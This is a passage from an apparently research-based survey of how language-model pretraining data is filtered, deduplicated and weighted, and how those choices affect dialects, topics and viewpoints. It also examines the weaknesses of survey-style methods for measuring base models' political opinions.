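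|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Pages shared on Reddit | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia, using a classifier | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning services (22%) |
| Wikipedia, using perplexity | Law (24%) | Women's fashion (24%) |

The last two filters both use Wikipedia as the standard, but their scores for topics were only weakly correlated (0.38). A filter's scores therefore depend on its method as well as its reference text. The sixth quality filter, the Gopher rules, removed 47 per cent of pages on women's fashion and 19 per cent of pages on law. Many low-scoring pages listed products, and the original sites probably relied on pictures.

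Because quality filters favour some topics over others, they also favour pages by people in some jobs. When the filter modelled on GPT-3 removed the bottom 10 per cent of pages, it removed 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages. When it kept only the top 10 per cent, it kept 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages. Across occupations, pages by people in more prestigious jobs scored slightly higher.

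Almost all the filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editing, but organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

The language detectors removed pages from some regions more often than from others. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a basic test for English. East Asian sites included many product catalogues, but pages from Asia still scored lowest after the team controlled for topic. Some of these pages were bilingual, and others contained names that the detectors did not recognise as belonging in English text. The team found no significant link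 between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, so national wealth alone does not explain the differences between regions.

These experiments tested one filter at a time, but developers usually apply several in a row, so the combined effect could be stronger or weaker. An occupation or topic that loses many pages may still be well represented if it had many to begin with.

### The C4 blocklist and African American Language

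The makers of C4 removed every page that contained a word on a public list of words considered obscene or otherwise bad. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version built without the list. The filter reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8 per cent, but it removed 21 per cent of the tokens because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that remained.

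Long documents are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and such words occur at random, a document of 400 words has about a 4 per cent chance of containing one. For a document of 4,000 words, the chance is 33 per cent.

Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist used to filter the C4 dataset disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. A blocklist removes pages that contain a listed word regardless of how the writer uses it, so it removes pages that use the word as an insult, but also pages that quote the insult to object to it and pages by people who use the word to describe themselves.

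In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak, remains in 12 open pretraining corpora. For example, a speaker may say "he running" without "is", or "he be driving" to mean that he drives regularly. The team used a classifier developed on Twitter posts to find documents in this variety. The table shows some of the results, including those for the baseline corpus, FineWeb-Edu.

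| Corpus | Share of documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, with little filtering | 0.18% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The figures for RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb are estimates from samples. The share in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of that in FineWeb. According to calculations from the team's counts, C4's blocklist removed 37 per cent of the documents labelled as African American Language, compared with 8 per cent of all documents.

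However, the labels are not very accurate. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found features of African American Language in 44.7 per cent of documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0 per cent of those to which it gave 0.9 or above. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of musicians. The true shares could therefore be even lower than in the table, unless the classifier also missed many documents that do contain African American Language.

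Some texts that do contain features of the variety are also poor evidence of everyday speech. Of the C4 documents that the native speakers agreed contained such features, they thought 51 per cent were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have been written by a person, and some of the rest were marketing posts in which companies imitated the style. Song lyrics were also common, and their swear words probably explain part of the blocklist's effect. As intended, the blocklist removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate for a language model to produce.

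Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, which is surprising given its formal style. The mainstream documents were longer on average (785 words or tokens, against 510), so length may explain some of the differences in removal.

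Better filters could not fully solve the problem. African American Language was rare even in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. When the team tested other sources, most filters rated transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or hip hop lyrics, but few such transcripts are available online. The team suggests that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering. It is also unclear how much of the data should be in African American Language. Not all African Americans use it, and people who speak it at home may write differently on a website, so African Americans' share of the population is only a rough guide.

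### What removing toxic text does

Removing offensive text has drawbacks, even though it seems easy to defend. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they used Perspective to remove documents with high toxicity scores. They then fine-tuned the models on test tasks and compared the results.

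The more toxic text the team removed, the less often the models produced toxic text. But the models also became worse at recognising it, which matters for developers who want to use them to moderate online comments. A filter that removed 24 per cent of C4 lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7 per cent, including on questions unrelated to toxicity. The smaller amount of training text may explain part of the drop. When the team instead removed the 8 per cent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, average performance rose by 1.7 per cent.

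Filtering for quality improved the models' scores on most tests and their ability to recognize toxic text, but it also made them produce more of it. The filter gave higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia and books, and the Pile's books contain a lot of profanity and sex. Text can be both well written and offensive, so a developer who wants both "high-quality" and "clean" data has to decide which matters more.

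Longpre and colleagues describe deciding how much text to remove, and what kind, as a normative choice. Toxicity scores also depend on whose reactions are used to define toxicity. Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which scores from Perspective matched the judgements of conservative white women, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic.

Pretraining is expensive, so each version of the data was used in only one or a few training runs. This makes the small differences in question answering less certain than the broad trade-off between avoiding toxic text and recognising it.

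### Quality filters as hidden choices of topic

Filters that score pages one by one also change the mix of topics in a corpus, even if nobody sets quotas for them. Wettig and colleagues tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from this change. They used a language model to define 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They then sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into these groups with small classifiers.

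The team applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM quality filters to the corpus and recorded what share of the selected text fell into each topic and format. They then built corpora with roughly the same shares, but picked the pages within each group at random. If a filter works only by favouring certain topics and formats, a model trained on the random pages should do as well as one trained on the filtered text. The table gives each 1-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tests and its perplexity on held-out text.

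| Training text | Average test score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline corpus, with only basic cleaning | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| Selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| Same topics and formats, random pages | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| Selected by the DCLM filter | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| Same topics and formats, random pages | 52.8 | 12.5 |

Copying the FineWeb-Edu filter's mixture of topics and formats recovered 84 per cent of the filter's gain. Most of the improvement in quality, at least as these tests measure it, therefore comes from the choice of topics and formats. Copying the DCLM filter's mixture recovered only 35 per cent of its gain, so that filter depends more on which pages it selects within each topic and format. It might, for example, be better at avoiding spelling mistakes or factual errors, which the topic and format labels do not capture.

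Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is more direct evidence than test scores of whether a base model mirrors the web. The models trained on filtered text did better on the tests than the baseline model but predicted the held-out text less well. A developer who chooses the filtered corpus therefore accepts a less accurate model of web text in exchange for higher test scores.

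### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter. Training on spam in its natural proportions would not make a model fairer, and filters often improve models even though they leave less text to train on. Longpre and colleagues found that removing the lowest-quality 9 per cent of C4 raised average performance on question answering by 2.5 per cent, but removing 27 per cent, including some of the best-scoring pages, lowered it by 3.1 per cent.

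A more specific defence is that filters work by removing bad text, and that their makers' taste in good text matters less than critics suppose. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly small selections from RedPajama-v2, using several reference collections. Stricter selection generally improved scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But for most reference collections, the models' ability to predict the reference text improved at first and then got worse. With the strictest selection, some models predicted it less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. If the filter worked by making the corpus more like the reference text, stricter selection should have improved these predictions too.

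The classifier gives a page a high score if g(x), how common it is in the reference text, is large compared with c(x), how common it is in the crawl. A page can therefore score highly mainly because it is unlike the crawl. Suppose one page is equally common in the reference text and the crawl, and a second is only a tenth as common in the reference text but almost absent from the crawl. The second page scores higher. The filter therefore favours the part of the reference text that least resembles ordinary web pages, and that part happens to be closer to the tests.

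This weakens the claim that a filter trained on Wikipedia simply makes a corpus more like Wikipedia. The selection still isn't neutral, because differing from the rest of the crawl is no better a definition of good writing than resembling Wikipedia. A page can differ from the reference text because it has poor spelling or because it uses a dialect the reference text lacks. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifier measures quality only in a limited sense, closer to similarity in style or subject. They also got the best ARC-Easy scores when they used ARC-Easy questions as the reference text.

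Test scores can justify a filter only for the purposes the tests measure, and different tests favor different topics. Wettig and colleagues calculated which mixtures of topics would best suit two common tests. The best mixture for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, contained much more science and technology. The best mixture for HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, contained more about homes, hobbies, fashion and beauty. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 34.3 but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.0.

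The available tests leave out many subjects and people, although developers could add more tests and some filters do well on a wide range of them. Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a developer who removes it may see no drop in scores. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) compares the cultural topics in web text from different regions with the tests available for them. Every combination of topic and region it covers has some web text, but 21 per cent have no test, so a developer who selects filters by their scores would not notice if a filter removed the text for those combinations.

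## Deduplication and source weights

After filtering a crawl, developers still have to decide how often the model will train on each remaining page. Deduplication removes repeated text, so a story that a thousand sites copied may count only once. Source weights then raise or lower the share of training each kind of text receives.

### How programs find duplicates

Exact deduplication is the simplest method. A program turns each document into a short number, called a hash, and deletes any document whose hash matches an earlier one. This misses copies that differ by even one character. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, also searched inside documents for identical passages of at least 50 tokens. In C4 they found one 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times, although C4's makers had already removed some duplicates.

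Near-duplicate methods look for documents that are almost the same. A program lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document, and compares the lists using Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of documents A and B is the number of runs of consecutive words they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. A 300-word article with no repeated phrases has 296 runs of five words. If a newspaper changes one word in the middle, five runs change, and the two versions share 291 of 301 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.97. Ten changes, spread well apart, lower the similarity to 0.71.

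Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so most developers estimate the similarity with a method called MinHash. The program hashes every run in a document and keeps only the smallest number. Two documents with similarity s have the same smallest number with probability s. The program repeats this with many different hash functions and divides the results into b groups of r numbers. It treats two documents as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one group agree, which happens with probability

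P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used 14 groups of 8 hashes to deduplicate FineWeb (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). With these settings, the formula gives two documents about a 5 per cent chance of matching if their similarity is 0.5, 77 per cent if it is 0.75, and 98.8 per cent if it is 0.85. The article with ten changed words would match the original about 61 per cent of the time, so chance helps determine whether an edited story counts as a copy. Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20, which gives a sharper cutoff but takes far more computation.

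The program then groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one from each. If A and B both match C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. FineWeb kept one document from each cluster at random. The K2 Team preferred documents from curated sources to crawled pages, and newer documents to older ones (*K2-V2*), so if a newspaper had revised an article, the later version would usually be the one kept.

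Semantic deduplication removes items that are similar in meaning. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee et al., 2024) describes one such method, SemDeDup, which uses an existing model to represent each item as a point in space. It sorts the points into clusters, treats those very close together as duplicates, and keeps one from each set of duplicates. Slyman and colleagues worked with captioned images, where duplicates might be photographs of the same object from different angles. Applied to text, the method could treat two passages as duplicates when different people make the same argument in their own words.

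### What repetition counts for

Suppose a news agency publishes a story that favours a new tax, and 1,000 newspaper sites carry it word for word. Another 100 people each write their own post against the tax. Before deduplication, 1,000 of the 1,100 documents, or 91 per cent, support the tax. Deduplication leaves one copy of the story, so only one document in 101, or about 1 per cent, then supports it.

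A news agency story that appears on a thousand sites could reasonably be counted a thousand times or once. The copies are evidence of how widely its position circulates, since editors may have chosen to run it and many people may have read it. But only one agency wrote it, and software may have placed it on most of the sites without any editor reading it. Whether to treat the repetition as noise depends on whether the corpus is meant to represent what gets published or what authors write.

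The result also depends on wording. If 50 of the newspapers had rewritten the story enough that the program did not detect the duplication, the position would have 51 documents out of 151, or 34 per cent. Similarly, deduplication reduces a letter-writing campaign to one document if its supporters all paste the same letter, but not if they are asked to use their own words. An organisation that can afford to write many different articles has the same advantage.

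State media may be a real example. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million articles from government-owned or government-influenced outlets in the FineWeb corpora. In Uyghur, such articles make up 17.8 per cent of the web data. The non-English corpus, FineWeb2, is already deduplicated, so verbatim copying probably does not explain that share.

### Why developers remove duplicates

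Keeping every copy also has drawbacks, the best known of which is memorisation. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it, then had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt. They counted the tokens that belonged to a stretch of at least 50 copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the data, such tokens made up 1.9 per cent of the output from the model trained on the original corpus, and between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent from the models trained on the deduplicated versions.

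When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the original model reproduced the continuation almost exactly in more than 40 per cent of cases. Reciting a memorised wire story is different from forecasting how often newspapers support a tax.

Deduplication also reduces the work of training, because it leaves less text. It shrank the corpora that Lee and colleagues studied by up to 19 per cent, and models trained on the smaller corpora predicted most other text about as well as before or better. It can also keep test passages out of the training text, where they would inflate the model's test scores.

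Lee and colleagues found that much of the repeated text in C4 came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities, dates and number of flights. Removing thousands of these is unlikely to exclude anyone's views. In news collections, however, many near-duplicates were the same article on several sites. In one pair, the only difference was that one version began with a place name and the other with the initials of the Associated Press. Their program identified 13.6 per cent of the documents in RealNews, a corpus of news articles, as near-duplicates, compared with 3.0 per cent in C4.

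Lee and colleagues did not study the possible harms of deduplication or which kinds of text it removes. They warn, however, that attributions often recur across documents, so deleting repeated passages could remove an attribution and leave the claim.

### Within one crawl or across all of them

A page that stays online for years can appear in dozens of Common Crawl snapshots. Developers have to decide whether to treat these appearances as copies of one document or count each snapshot's copy separately. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tried both on 96 snapshots, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering.

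The first method was to deduplicate across all the snapshots, working backwards from the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90 per cent of the text in the oldest snapshots, but models trained on the result scored hardly better than models trained on text with duplicates. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores.

To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across all crawls had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on the result and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages, probably because good pages tended to stay online and turn up again in later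 crawls.

The final FineWeb corpus therefore gives more weight to pages that appear in several crawls. In another test, keeping only one page per web address removed 71.5 per cent of the 20 trillion tokens and lowered the scores. A page's persistence across crawls may be a reasonable sign of quality, but it also depends on who can pay to keep a site running and how often the crawler returns to it.

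Small experiments can miss the effects of deduplication. Penedo and colleagues calculated that even if every document occurred 100 times in a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, almost none would occur twice in a random sample of 1 billion tokens. They therefore ran their deduplication trials on 350 billion tokens, but a full training run would still contain more repetition.

### Restoring some of the repetition

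Other developers deduplicate everything and then deliberately repeat some documents. The K2 Team removes duplicates across 99 crawls so that any repetition is "a design choice, not an accident". According to *K2-V2*, deduplication lets developers control the pretraining distribution instead of relying on the proportions in the original sources.

The team repeats a crawled document according to how many duplicates it had. A document with 2 to 5 duplicates gets a weight of 3, one with up to 100 gets 5, one with up to 1,000 gets 8, and one with more than 1,000 gets 10. The team chose these numbers by judgement, with the help of small experiments.

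Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, call their version "rehydration". They first deduplicate all the text in a language and record the size of each cluster of duplicates. They then measure the percentage of documents their quality filters remove at each cluster size. They give a weight of 10 to the size with the lowest removal rate, 1 to any size with a rate above the overall average, and intermediate weights to the sizes in between.

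In French and most other languages checked for FineWeb2, the filters removed the most documents among pages that occurred only once and pages with the most copies. The most-copied text therefore gets the lowest weight in FineWeb2, but the highest in K2-V2. The K2 Team's analysis partly supports the lower weight, since clusters of 1,000 or more documents mostly contained standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. The weight given to the largest clusters matters little for K2-V2, because documents with more than 1,000 duplicates make up less than 0.01 per cent of its training mix.

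The methods give very different results for the wire story. The table assumes that the story appeared in ten crawls and each of the 100 posts in only one.

| Treatment of copies | Weight of the wire story | Weight of the posts | Share supporting the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Keep one copy per crawl | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Keep one copy, then apply K2-V2's weights | 8 | 100 | 7% |
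| Keep one copy overall | 1 | 100 | 1% |

### Source weights

Developers also assign weights to whole sources. The average number of times that training passes over a source is

passes = source weight × total training tokens / tokens in the source

In an early example of source weighting, described in its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave more weight to sources it considered better. Common Crawl had 410 billion tokens after filtering and made up 60 per cent of a training run of 300 billion tokens, so training covered it only 0.44 times on average. Training covered English Wikipedia about 3.4 times, so a sentence from Wikipedia was used, on average, nearly eight times as often as one from the filtered crawl.

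K2-V2 is a recent model with a fully documented mixture. The table adds up the detailed figures in the K2 Team's report.

| Source | Words collected | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages, except the selected ones below | about 2.8 trillion | 30.2% |
| Web pages selected for quality and format | 695 billion | 27.2% |
| Selected pages with questions and answers added | 950 billion | 15.8% |
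| Computer code | 525 billion | 14.2% |
| Academic papers | 107 billion | 4.4% |
| Mathematics | 169 billion | 3.0% |
| Encyclopedias, court opinions, patents and other sources | 92 billion | 3.0% |
| Arabic and parallel translations | 204 billion | 2.1% |

The selected pages contain about a fifth of the words on the English web pages but make up nearly half of the plain web text in the training mix. Many of these pages appear again in the third row, and the two rows together account for 43 per cent of the mix.

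Developers can also choose weights automatically by searching for the mixture with the best predicted test score, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3.

A hypothetical corpus contains only an encyclopedia and a forum. Half the encyclopedia's verdicts on the tax are "unfair", as are 80 per cent of the forum's. If verdicts are equally common in both sources, weights of 10 per cent for the encyclopedia and 90 per cent for the forum make 77 per cent of the verdicts in training "unfair". Developers might find that weighting the two equally gives the best score on a science exam. That change would lower the share of "unfair" verdicts to 65 per cent, although the exam has no questions about tax. If they used a test of everyday conversation instead, they might give the forum more weight, which would raise the share.

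Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that the tests behind FineWeb2 do not measure bias or diversity.

### Whether these are only technical choices

Developers can fairly describe deduplication and source weighting as engineering, because the reasons for doing them needn't be political. Removing duplicates saves computing time, reduces memorisation and makes tests more reliable, and source weights help a model learn more from a limited budget. Many of the largest clusters of duplicates are also boilerplate, so the wire story may be an unusually bad case.

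As with quality filters, the effects on different opinions could largely cancel out, and Ceron and colleagues suggest that variations in data curation may have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political properties. Even if the overall balance is stable, the balance on particular issues could still change a lot, for example on an issue where a news agency's story dominates the coverage.

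No published study seems to have measured how deduplicating text changes the balance of viewpoints or social groups in a language model. The closest evidence comes from models that match images with captions. Slyman and colleagues trained such models on about 375 million captioned images and on the half that remained after deduplication with SemDeDup. Scores on standard tasks barely changed. But when the models had to recognise people's occupations and other roles in photographs, the gap in accuracy between genders grew. Gaps by skin tone and age grew in some cases and shrank in others.

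The team then changed the rule for choosing which duplicate to keep, which had ignored who was in the image. The new rule favoured images of groups that were poorly represented among those already kept. This reduced the gaps in nearly all the cases they studied, with similar scores on the standard tasks, so efficiency did not determine which images to keep in this experiment.

These results may not carry over to text, especially since most text corpora use MinHash rather than semantic deduplication. For language models, the claim that deduplication encodes a judgement about whose views count is inferred from how training works. The deduplication rule changes the proportions in the training text, and the loss rewards a model for copying those proportions. Researchers could measure the effect by training otherwise identical models with different weights for repeated documents and comparing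 their forecasts on disputed questions. FineWeb2's records of cluster sizes would make this possible in many languages.

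## Whether survey questions can reveal a base model's opinions

Most researchers elicit base models' forecasts on disputed questions with a method borrowed from opinion polling. They give a model a multiple-choice question, record the probability it assigns to each answer, and compare those probabilities with the share of survey respondents who chose each answer.

### How the method works

Santurkar and colleagues introduced the usual version in 2023. The prompt contains a question, a list of options labelled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer" followed by a colon. The researcher looks up the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 100 per cent.

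Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters suits a fine-tuned model, but a base model may continue "Answer:" with a letter, the words of an option, an explanation or a blank line for a pupil to fill in. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to total 100 per cent hides how unlikely the model was to answer with a letter at all. If the four letters have a combined probability of 4 per cent, and A has 3 of those 4 points, the method reports a 75 per cent preference for A. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found that when they asked base models a yes-or-no question directly, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens.

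Large base models can handle the multiple-choice format on exam questions, as the GPT-4 base model's good calibration shows. But an opinion question has no correct answer, and the prompt usually doesn't indicate who is answering.

### Answers that follow the letters

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested the method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, most of them base models. It asked them 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts such as sex, income and health insurance, and the answers of about 3.2 million people are public.

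People's answers vary much more on some questions than on others. Americans divide almost evenly on the question about a person's sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether the person has given birth in the past year. The base models' answers varied about equally on both questions. The amount of variation depended mainly on the model's size, which suggested that the models were responding to something other than the questions.

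Much of the explanation was a preference for the letter A. When the team shuffled the options so that each one appeared beside each letter equally often, every model favoured whichever option was labelled A. Models with up to a few billion parameters chose it almost every time. The team then shuffled the letters too, so that A could appear anywhere in the list, and found that the preference for the letter was generally stronger than the preference for the first position. The team suspected that small models favour "A" because many English sentences begin with it. Even more begin with "I", and when the team replaced the label "B" with "I", the small models switched to "I". With less distinctive letters such as R, S and N, the preference for a label weakened somewhat, but position mattered more.

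Averaging a model's answers over all the orders removes this bias. After that correction, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, whatever the size of the model. Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose a model ignores the options and gives the labels probabilities π₁ to πₖ. Over all the orders, each option carries each label equally often, so its average probability is

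(π₁ + … + πₖ) / k = 1/k

A model with a leaning can still produce a nearly even result, however, because a strong preference for a letter can hide a weaker one for an answer. Suppose the wording alone would make a model favour "unfair" over "fair" by 70 per cent to 30, but the label A multiplies the odds of the option beside it by 20. The model then gives "unfair" a probability of 98 per cent when it is labelled A and 10 per cent when it is labelled B. The average is 54 per cent, so most of the leaning has disappeared.

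Fine-tuning made the corrected answers less even, but in most cases no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the US population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The main findings did not change across eight variations of the prompt, including some that named the survey.

### Why even answers resemble some groups

A model that splits its answers evenly across the options will still resemble some groups more than others. One measure of the difference is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answers on each option. An even split over four options gives each 25 per cent. That is 20 points from a group that answers 40/30/20/10 and 60 points from a group that answers 85/5/5/5, whatever the question is about. A group with the opposite opinions to the first, answering 10/20/30/40,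 is also 20 points away.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used other measures of distance and found the same pattern in real surveys, both in the census data and in opinion surveys covering 60 US social groups and 60 countries. Models appeared most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic. These groups had the most even answers among those defined by ideology, income and religion. Training text may still affect a model's opinions, but this ranking of groups is not evidence that it does, because a model that ignored the questions would produce much the same ranking.

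### The false centre

A model whose answers don't depend on the questions can look like a moderate on a test that places people between left and right. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examined this with the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. The test has 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and gives each respondent an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), both from −10 to +10.

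The team reconstructed the scoring rules and worked out what results various ways of answering without regard to content would produce. They also averaged each model's answers over four arrangements of the labels and options to offset preferences for particular letters and positions.

| Way of answering | Economic and social score |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0 and 0 |
| Always the first option, in the standard order | 0.0 and +4.36 |
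| Always the first option, averaged over the four arrangements | 0 and 0 |
| Always "agree", wherever it stands | Can move towards an edge |

A habit of picking the first option makes a model look authoritarian without the averaging and centrist with it. A single set of random answers may also score some distance from the centre, because the reconstructed weights imply a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic scale and 1.2 on the social one.

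The smallest of the eight models, Google's Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, so Debevc and colleagues looked at its individual answers. It had chosen one of the two "strongly" options for 79 per cent of the economic statements, which a moderate would be unlikely to do. Its answers leaned left half the time and right half the time, as expected by chance. Larger models' answers leaned more consistently in one direction. All eight models were fine-tuned, but opposing answers would also cancel out in a base model's score.

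Random answering may explain why base models scored near the centre in Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. He compared them with an imaginary model that picked answers at random, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again found base models near the centre on political tests, but three other methods in the same report showed a very mild lean.

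### When the wording changes

People's survey answers also depend on wording and order, so some of a model's instability might accurately reflect human behaviour. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* with 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in a way known to shift people's answers. For example, people tend to agree with a question that begins "Wouldn't you agree", and in written surveys they favour options near the top of the list. Other pairs differed only in typing errors or scrambled letters, which people ignore.

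None of the nine models changed its answers as people do for all five kinds of wording change, and all nine reacted significantly to misspellings. Llama 2 70B, a base model, came closest to the human pattern. Fine-tuning made the models less like human respondents by this measure, because the chat models generally reacted less to changes of wording than the base models they were made from and tended to react more to misspellings.

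Researchers who can see only a model's written answers have fewer ways to correct for the order of the options. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, concludes that shuffling the options is their only workable remedy, because telling a model that the order is random does not remove the bias. Shuffling may not bring the answers closer to those of real people, though. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, a recent fine-tuned model, answered policy questions in the role of many different citizens. The results differed from the real population's by an average of 31 percentage points with the options in their original order and 33 points with the options shuffled.

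### Forced choice and free text

A multiple-choice test also requires the model to pick a side. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the Political Compass Test to ten fine-tuned models without telling them that they had to choose. Four models gave no valid answer to any statement, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time. Most of the invalid answers the team examined presented arguments for both sides. When the team did force a choice, small changes in the wording of the request could reverse the answer. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements across ten near-identical phrasings. Answers also changed when the models could write freely.

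Reading only the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters adds another error. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these probabilities are a very poor guide to what fine-tuned models go on to write, especially on sensitive topics where a model may refuse. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that the written answers were more stable than the letter probabilities when the prompt changed. Written answers aren't obviously better for a base model, which may continue the text without answering the question.

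*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced-choice tests. It acknowledges that fixed options miss much of a political view, but argues that they give a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites Rozado's finding that different tests point in the same direction. This argument is reasonable for fine-tuned models that do answer the questions, but weaker for base models, because tests will also agree if they all score random answers as centrist.

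### Steadier methods and what they assume

Asking each question in many ways and averaging the results reduces the influence of any single phrasing. The versions must mean the same thing and must not be picked to favour one result. Even then, a model that ignores content will end up in the centre.

Asking about both a statement and its negation can reveal a model that agrees regardless of content, since it will agree both that a tax is unfair and that it is not unfair. Many questionnaires cannot detect this tendency. On the Political Compass Test, agreement counts towards the same side for 31 of the 43 statements with social weight. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which covers 107 issues in Swedish politics, none of the six assistants tested wrote mostly against the proposition on any neutrally worded issue. The paper cautions that this result may reflect the choice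 and wording of the propositions as well as the models' behaviour.

Another approach is to give a base model a document to continue. Haller and colleagues used a Swiss questionnaire that 192 members of parliament had filled in. Each prompt listed one member's "yes" or "no" answers to 60 political questions, followed by another statement, such as "In the long term, everyone benefits from a free market economy," and the model had to predict that member's answer. The team measured bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of members who had agreed, so a model counts as biased only if it overestimates or underestimates agreement on average.

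The examples taught base models to answer "yes" or "no" and made the results more consistent. Across 50 paraphrases, the bias scores of the two Llama 3.1 base models had a standard deviation of less than 5 percentage points. The fine-tuned versions varied by more than 23 points when asked without examples.

Steady scores can still be meaningless. The base version of OLMo 7B, an earlier model from Ai2, had the steadiest scores of all, but it answered "no" in all 1,222 cases, which combined seven statements with different members' answers. It therefore rejected both the claim for the free market and a statement that the state must redistribute wealth. When the team shortened the list of examples, the model no longer always answered "no", so even this pattern depended on the prompt.

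Replacing the members' real answers with random ones gave similar stability, so showing the format accounted for much of the benefit. But the random answers sometimes changed the direction of the measured bias, and the last example in the list had a strong influence. The method assumes that a model treats the answers as one person's views and uses them to predict that person's next answer. The Llama base models did this poorly. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 54.5 per cent accuracy, below the 61.6 per cent that always guessing the more common answer would have achieved.

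Free continuations suit a base model best because the model only has to continue a text. A researcher supplies the start of a sentence, as Tam did with 84 political prompts, draws many continuations and classifies the views in them. The method is reliable only if the classifier is accurate and the openings are a fair selection. In Rozado's study, the software that matched models' replies to the permitted answers agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

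Researchers can also look for political information in a model's internal activity rather than its output, as Tam did. This assumes that the pattern they find means the same thing in every model they examine, and that the pattern affects what those models write.

Despite these difficulties, some measurements seem to capture more than noise. Ceron and colleagues found that most base models' stances correlate strongly with the slant of their training text, which would be hard to explain if the stances were random.

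### What "opinion" can mean for a base model

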